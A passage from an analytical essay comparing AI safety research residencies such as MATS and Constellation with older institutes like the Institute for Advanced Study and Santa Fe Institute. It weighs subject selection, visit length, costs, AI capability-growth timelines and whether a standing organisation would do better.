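Two years may also be too soon for the longest stays. A resident on the two-year Anchor track would only just be leaving, and at Jussieu joint papers took at least two years to appear. AI researchers usually post their papers online much sooner than laboratory scientists publish theirs, so a count after two years would still be useful. But MATS should repeat it after four.

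The result would apply only to applicants near the admission cutoff. The strongest applicants might gain less from a residency, because they already know many of the people they would meet there. But the result would be useful if MATS were deciding whether to pay for five more places, because applicants just below the cutoff would fill them.

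## Which features AI safety residencies share, lack and could adopt

The four older institutes and the main AI safety programmes have made the six decisions as follows.

| Programme | Subject | Who selects visitors | Length | Visitors' income | Lasting researchers | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | Each Member's own, plus one yearly topic in mathematics | Permanent faculty | One term to two years | Stipend, salary or sabbatical pay | About 25 professors | Historians get two memberships in a lifetime |
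| Santa Fe Institute | Each researcher's own, or a working group's question | Resident researchers and the science office | Days to weeks, or up to three years for postdocs | Mostly an outside employer | About 30 professors and postdocs | Renewable external appointments |
| Isaac Newton Institute | Outsiders propose, a committee chooses | Organisers | Four weeks to six months | An outside employer, with help towards living costs | Almost none | Follow-on workshop |
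| Simons Institute | Outsiders propose, a committee chooses | Organisers, partly through open calls | Usually one semester | Fellowships for some junior researchers | Few | Reunion workshop |
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | Each fellow's own, within focus areas | Staff | Three to six months | An employer or grant, with free housing, travel and meals | Other organisations' staff in the same building | At most six months in any two years |
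| MATS Residency | Each resident's own | Staff | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | Staff and outside advisers | Four to eight weeks of support |
| PIBBSS residency | Mathematical approaches to alignment | PIBBSS | Six weeks | $6,000 to $15,000 | Mentors | Participants look for grants |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) | Mathematics of AI safety | Unknown | One semester | Unknown | Two founders | Unknown |

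### Copied or merely similar

The two groups share several features, but only one of them comes with a statement about where it came from.

| Shared feature | Older institute | AI safety programme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors choose their own subject | Princeton | Constellation, MATS | Resemblance |
| A limit on returning | Princeton's history school | Constellation | Resemblance |
| An employer keeps paying the visitor | Newton Institute | Constellation | Resemblance |
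| Daily meals as a way to meet | Princeton | Constellation, MATS | Resemblance |
| One subject for a whole semester | Simons Institute | MAISI | Resemblance |
| Seminars for learning and for research, with working groups | Simons Institute, Santa Fe | MAISI | Documented borrowing, but from university mathematics departments |

The last entry rests on Be Giant's report of MAISI's plans. The closest thing to a documented link with Princeton is a proposal, not yet carried out, in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026). It is for a new institution with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year, "closer in spirit to the Institute for Advanced Study" than to the much larger laboratories that others have proposed. *AI Governance* compares the two institutions in scale and spirit but does not identify a rule or procedure that the new one would adopt.

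So the AI safety programmes probably arrived at most of these features independently. An organiser who wants visitors to talk to one another can think of shared lunches without having read about the institute in Princeton. The programmes may therefore lack other features because they never considered them, not because they rejected them.

### Subjects that outsiders propose

A researcher can bring a project to MATS or Constellation, but cannot propose a subject for twenty other people to work on for the term. The staff decide what each programme is for. They may decide well, but they hear mostly from people already in the field, and MATS's three current priorities all interest the big AI companies too.

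An open call for subjects would reach people with different ideas, so the staff would not have to think of every subject themselves. For example, an expert on aircraft accidents and a computer scientist might propose a four-month program on how to investigate failures in which no single component broke. Neither would have to move into AI safety permanently.

The main drawback is the amount of senior people's time this takes. If twenty teams apply, three committee members spend two hours on each proposal and nine members then meet for a day, the round takes nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks. The organisers of the winning programme will spend far longer on invitations and planning.

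In a field this small, though, the committee would know most of the proposers, and the process might add paperwork but still reflect the staff's own priorities. A rule like Edinburgh's, under which members don't judge proposals from friends or recent collaborators, would help a little. Filling half the committee from neighbouring fields such as cryptography, economics or engineering would help more. Those members couldn't always tell whether a proposal mattered for AI safety, but they would know whether its mathematics or economics was good.

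AI safety organisations can also use the committees that mathematics institutes already have. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, lists a winter school on mechanistic estimation for neural networks, which roughly means predicting a network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of from trials. The school's organisers include MAISI's two founders and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. A safety organisation that brings its subject to a mathematics institute also gets a building, experienced staff and an audience of mathematicians, but it has to accept the institute's timetable.

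### How far ahead a programme can fix its subject

That timetable may be the most serious obstacle to borrowing from the Newton Institute. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4.2 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the estimate is for tasks that a system completes four times out of five. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives roughly four months. If the length doubles every d months, then over a wait of t months it grows by a factor of

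2^(t/d)

With d = 4, the waits at different institutes look like this:

| Wait between fixing the subject and starting | Where it occurs | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | MAISI, slightly less from announcement to first semester | 1 | 2 times |
| 14 months | Simons Institute, at its fastest | 3.5 | 11 times |
| 24 months | Newton Institute, at the short end of its usual range | 6 | 64 times |
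| 36 months | Newton Institute, at the long end | 9 | 512 times |

Suppose a committee chooses a subject when the best AI systems can complete tasks that take a person one hour. If that length doubles every four months, the best systems will complete 64-hour tasks, or eight working days of work, when the programme starts two years later, and 128-hour tasks when it ends four months after that. The trend may not last, and it was measured largely on software and security tasks, so it is weaker evidence about other abilities. Even if each doubling took eight months, the length would grow eightfold during the two-year wait.

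Some subjects would be out of date by the time a programme on them opened. A programme on how to test agents that work for an hour would open when agents could work for more than a week. A programme on the weaknesses of one family of models might open after every company had stopped using them.

Other subjects would hardly go out of date. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. RESI gives the example of cryptography. Early codes were repeatedly attacked and repaired. Then researchers defined security and invented methods, such as public-key encryption, that met the definition under stated assumptions. These methods have withstood decades of attack and an enormous growth in computing power. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety. A definition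 of safe delegation, or a proof that some form of oversight is impossible, would apply to a system however long its tasks were, if its assumptions still held. The question of who should pay when an AI agent causes harm will also still be relevant in two years.

Even a lasting question can now go out of date, because an AI system may answer it first. The nonprofit Resolution cites the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as a sign of how well AI systems now do mathematical research. It also suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current systems lack the best researchers' judgement about what is worth proving. If that remains true for a few years, a committee should prefer subjects where people still have to find the right question over lists of precise conjectures.

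The wait between announcement and start can be less than three months. The University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025) announced the six-week programme there on 25 August, ten weeks before it started on 3 November, although the organisers must have chosen the subject earlier. The UK AI Security Institute gave slightly more notice for a much shorter event, an invitation-only three-day conference in London at the end of October 2025. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, advertised it on 8 August to people who use proof assistants, and said that one aim was to bring in theorists who had never worked on safety. A shorter programme does not always have a shorter wait. SLMath opened applications for its new month-long programmes in September 2025, and the first will run in spring 2027.

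An eight-month cycle looks feasible. Proposers could have one month to write a few pages, and the committee another to choose. The organisers would then have two months to invite people, and the invitees four months to arrange leave. Task length would have grown fourfold by the residency's first day and eightfold by its last.

Eight months' notice is still awkward for professors, who have to settle their teaching well ahead. A programme could instead invite them a year in advance for a term on a broad subject, such as the oversight of AI agents, and have the organisers choose the exact problem four months before the start. The professors would know when they needed leave, and only one doubling would pass between the choice of problem and the start of the term. In one of MATS's mentored research groups, the mentor and participants choose even later, aiming to settle on a topic by the second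 week.

Residents who choose their own subject are also affected by the growth in AI systems' abilities after they arrive. During a two-year project at MATS, the length of the tasks these systems can complete will double six times. This makes the reviews every twelve weeks more useful, even if they can seem fussy for long research, because task length grows by about 60% between reviews.

### A standing faculty

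At Princeton, the researchers who choose the visitors will share a building with them for the next year. They can judge a proposal in their own subject, and they remember which visits went well. Constellation and MATS leave the choice to staff, whose main work is running programmes. Staff can ask advisers for help, but an adviser with a full-time job at an AI company spends an hour on an application and may never meet the applicant.

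A faculty is expensive. The Technology Policy Institute's budget is about $860,000 a year for each of its fourteen scholars, which presumably includes support staff, offices and events. Even three scholars at that rate would cost $2.6 million a year, as much as the salaries of about seventeen MATS residents on the lowest pay.

Senior people are also scarce. Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn, wrote when it started in 2023 that AI safety lacked senior researchers and mentors for newcomers. Resolution made a similar complaint in 2026. A faculty of fourteen would have to take most of its members from other safety organisations, and those members might favour applicants who worked on the same topics as they did. At Princeton a new professor arrives every few years and a School's interests change slowly, whereas AI safety might need to abandon a whole line of work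 within two years.

Most of this trouble comes from making faculty permanent, which isn't necessary for faculty who select visitors. Santa Fe's resident professors have renewable five-year terms. A programme the size of MATS could probably afford two or three researchers on similar terms, who would spend a tenth of their time choosing and introducing visitors and would provide institutional memory and some expert judgement. The evidence from Princeton makes a larger faculty hard to justify, because much of the money there pays for the professors' own research.

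### Lasting external appointments

MATS residents keep access to a community after they leave, but external professors at the Santa Fe Institute have a more definite tie, with a title, a fixed term and an expectation of coming back. That tie can support work that neither side would easily do alone. The institute's *SFI researchers help lead national institutes on AI* describes a five-year project on AI assistants for mental health, funded by a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation. The project includes a resident professor, Melanie Mitchell, and an external one, Melanie Moses of the University of New Mexico. They might have started working together without the appointment, since Moses's university is about an hour's drive from the institute.

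The nearest equivalent to Santa Fe's arrangement in AI safety may be the group that the Cosmos Institute announced in 2026 in *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group*. Its members, who include a philosophy professor in Texas and a head of safety research at Microsoft, also keep their main jobs.

External appointments would suit people the residencies now miss. A professor in São Paulo with school-age children cannot move to Berkeley for six months, but she might visit for two weeks every January and spend an hour a month talking with a resident by phone. The appointment would also give her a reason to work on safety between visits and perhaps to send her students to the residency.

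It would cost little. If twenty people each visited for two weeks a year, at $6,000 a visit for flights and rent, the total would be $120,000, less than the lowest salary for one MATS resident. The programme would also need a staff member to keep in touch with them, because the titles would soon become meaningless without regular contact.

However, lasting ties can make a programme insular, because regular visitors take up places that newcomers could have had. The average Santa Fe appointment probably lasts about twelve years. Three-year terms with at most one renewal would bring in new people, and the programme could publish a list of the appointees who had visited. AI safety has an extra difficulty, because some of the most useful candidates work for companies whose models the residents may want to criticise. Company employees could hold appointments but take no part in choosing or reviewing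 residents. With those limits, external appointments seem to be the cheapest improvement available, and a programme could drop them after three years if nobody visited.

### A whole programme on one question

Thirty MATS residents working on thirty different subjects across three offices may have little of substance to say to each other. The Sydney programme avoided this by gathering people around one broad subject for six weeks. The univalent foundations group at Princeton went further by working on a single project, its book.

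A shared object can also help during a much shorter visit. In *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, Roberts (2026) describes mathematicians who spent a week in October 2025 adding material to a proof assistant on partial differential equations, which describe heat, waves and flowing water. Work like this gives participants a common topic of conversation. A safety programme might build a shared library of formal definitions, or try to write one complete safety case for a hypothetical AI agent.

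MATS could try this without giving up free choice. At the School of Mathematics in Princeton, the special year takes about 20 of 85 memberships. MATS could reserve ten of its thirty yearly places for people working on one question, in one office, for the same four months. Those ten would form 45 pairs of people who meet nearly every day.

There is a good case that AI safety is too young for programmes built around one question, but the loss from a bad choice would be limited. Nobody knows which question is the right one, and a bad choice would waste a term of several good researchers' time. It may also make a fashionable idea more fashionable. However, ten people working for four months is 40 person-months, compared with 360 for thirty residents over a full year. A one-month trial with ten people would risk only ten. At the Isaac Newton Institute, eight of the eleven programmes in 2024–25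 lasted one month.

The question needs to be narrow. "Mathematics of AI safety" covers both number theorists who want to prove things about networks and economists who want to design incentives for them, so participants in a semester on that theme could each end up choosing their own topic, with only the label in common. MAISI's learning seminars and working groups may narrow the theme in the first month.

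### Bringing the same small group back

Two people who meet in the fourth month of a six-month stay have little time to work together before one of them leaves. A programme could invite them back for a week at a time, as the American Institute of Mathematics does with small groups over several years. Three visits for a group of four would cost $36,000, at $3,000 per person per visit.

Residents may not need help to keep collaborating after they go home, since the laboratories that moved apart at Jussieu kept writing together. But two residents who have known each other for only eight weeks have much less to build on than those laboratories did, and each returns to colleagues who want their attention.

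Old friends could also apply for the money just to get a free week in California. A programme could prevent this by restricting return visits to groups that formed during a residency and include at least two people who had not published together before. Constellation already lets a fellow split a stay in two, but the fellow's collaborator may have used all six months of their own stay.

In AI safety, return visits also give a group an occasion to ask whether its question still makes sense. If the group meets every six months, AI systems will have gone through one and a half doublings between meetings. People who stay at home and send each other drafts are more likely to finish the paper they planned without reconsidering the question.

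### What thirty visitors cost

These changes would compete with the stays for money. At MATS's published rates, salaries for 30 people would cost between $1.55 million and $2.85 million for four months, or between $4.65 million and $8.55 million for a year.

If all thirty are professors whose universities keep paying them, the programme has to cover only travel, housing and meals. If rent and meals cost $4,000 a month each and flights cost $2,000 each, thirty four-month visits cost $540,000. The money needed for thirty one-year salaries at MATS's lowest rate would fund eight such programmes, or 240 visits.

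Universities are more likely to agree to a four-month leave than a twelve-month one. Many American universities pay professors their full salary for a one-term sabbatical but only half for a whole year. To bring everyone up to full pay, a year-long programme at MATS's lowest rate would then need up to $77,500 per person, or $2.3 million in total, excluding rent.

A programme that relied entirely on universities would exclude the engineers, recent graduates and independent researchers whom MATS wants to attract. A mixture would be better. With twenty professors on paid leave and ten people on MATS's rates, four months would cost between $1.06 million and $1.49 million, including living costs for everyone. This is less than the cost of paying thirty people the lowest MATS salary, and the ten paid places would go to people who could not otherwise come.

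Of course, the work of the twenty professors is not free. Their universities pay for it, and somebody else has to teach their courses.

### Why some of the old design will not transfer

**Computing.** Unlike mathematicians, researchers who train models need many expensive chips. MATS gives each technical fellow in its winter 2027 mentored programme a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times the stipend. If thirty residents each used that much, four months of computing would cost $1.9 million, more than their salaries at the lowest rate. Short visits also use the money less efficiently, because newcomers may need weeks to learn the local system. This is one reason the thematic programme, which needs little equipment, suits theory better than experiments.

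Programmes will not be able to buy access to some models. Resolution expects that AI companies may keep their most advanced systems from outside researchers who have not invested heavily in security. A visitor who stays for eight weeks is harder to vet than an employee, and an open building with forty new people every term is hard to secure. Programmes may have to keep such work in a separate room for longer-term residents, which would prevent some of the casual conversation that visits are for.

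**Results that may be unsafe to publish.** The Newton Institute opens most events to anyone and puts many of them online. A safety programme can do the same for a lecture on learning theory, but not for one on a new way to make a model help with a weapon. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly, subject to a review of whether a result could do harm. Visitors complicate this because they go home with whatever they have learned, and their employers may have different rules about publication. The simplest remedy is to agree on the rules before anyone arrives and, for large open programmes, to pick subjects that are unlikely to produce dangerous results.

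**Few funders.** A public research council, a university and a private foundation support the Newton Institute, while MAISI's first $10 million came from one donor. Other sources offer modest sums. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is sharing a little over $5 million among eleven grantees, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That would barely cover thirty MATS residents for a year at the lowest rate. According to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the British government's agency for ambitious research is funding 15 projects of up to £500,000 each, a total of at most £7.5 million. These grants pay people to work where they already are, and a funder who likes that arrangement may need persuading to pay for a building as well.

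A programme with one funder should be careful about making long-term commitments. It can set aside money in advance for three-year external appointments and return visits, but a permanent faculty would cost too much to fund this way.

**Many AI safety residents have no job to return to.** The older institutes rely on universities to employ their visitors before and after the visit. Without such a post, a resident's income stops when the residency ends, which is why MATS offers help with finding a job and Princeton mostly does not need to. These residents also need results before their money runs out, so they are less able than a professor to spend four months on an idea that might fail.

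Residencies may now be able to attract more tenured visitors. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post by a researcher who had tried to interest colleagues in the dangers of AI, reports that they reacted with disbelief the year before and now also ask what they should do. This is one person's impression, and many of those mathematicians are more worried about their jobs than about the survival of humanity. Still, a paid semester with a post to return to is much easier to offer them than a new career. Younger visitors have different needs. RESI, which plans its own active visitor programme, promises to support junior researchers' credit and careers but has not yet explained how.

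### Would a standing organisation do better?

All of these proposals assume that visits are a good way to make progress on AI safety. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus took a different view in June 2026, when they announced a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. They want it to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and they hope to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

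Resolution's founders argue that researchers in different fields need to talk often, because they expect advances in one area to solve problems in another. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides between them. Game theory may show that honest argument is the best strategy for both systems, but this is useless if ordinary training never leads them to that strategy. Learning theory could show whether it does, so specialists in the two fields need to pass results back and forth many times. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate organisations that share ideas every six months will have six rounds of exchange, which the founders point out is very few.

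A visiting programme does better than that while it lasts, because its participants can talk every day. But a single four-month stay covers only about a ninth of the three years, and contact afterwards is likely to fall back to something like the pace that Resolution warns about.

The founders also argue that one large organisation can pay once for the security needed to work with the most advanced models and for the engineers who build tools to automate research, and that it can attract a large donation more easily. A residency that admits ten people every four months could not easily do any of this. The founders chose to be independent rather than join an AI company, partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles.

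This argument is strong for work that needs engineers, expensive computing and daily contact over years, but weaker as a case against visits. The founders admit that they may add to the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. They also do not plan to train anyone who still needs much mentoring, so they depend on other organisations to do that. They welcome ideas for postdoc-like posts where younger researchers could follow their own plans.

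It also can't easily hire people who don't want to leave their jobs. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics before he helped to found Resolution. Most professors will not do that for a subject that is new to them, but a one-term visit is a much smaller commitment.

Visits may have helped Sequent to form. Murfet was one of the organisers of the Sydney programme in late 2025, and Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute took part. About six months later, people from Murfet's group and Lau's institute set up Sequent together. Its founders credit their experience of working together but don't mention Sydney, and the two groups already had close ties, so the programme may have made no difference.

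Standing organisations and visitors have worked together before. The Technology Policy Institute credits the RAND Corporation and affiliated researchers with developing the main ideas of nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and second-strike capability, over about fifteen years. If AI safety has only three years, Resolution is right that most of the work will be done by people already in the same building. It could still set aside five desks for visitors, who could join work its staff had already begun.
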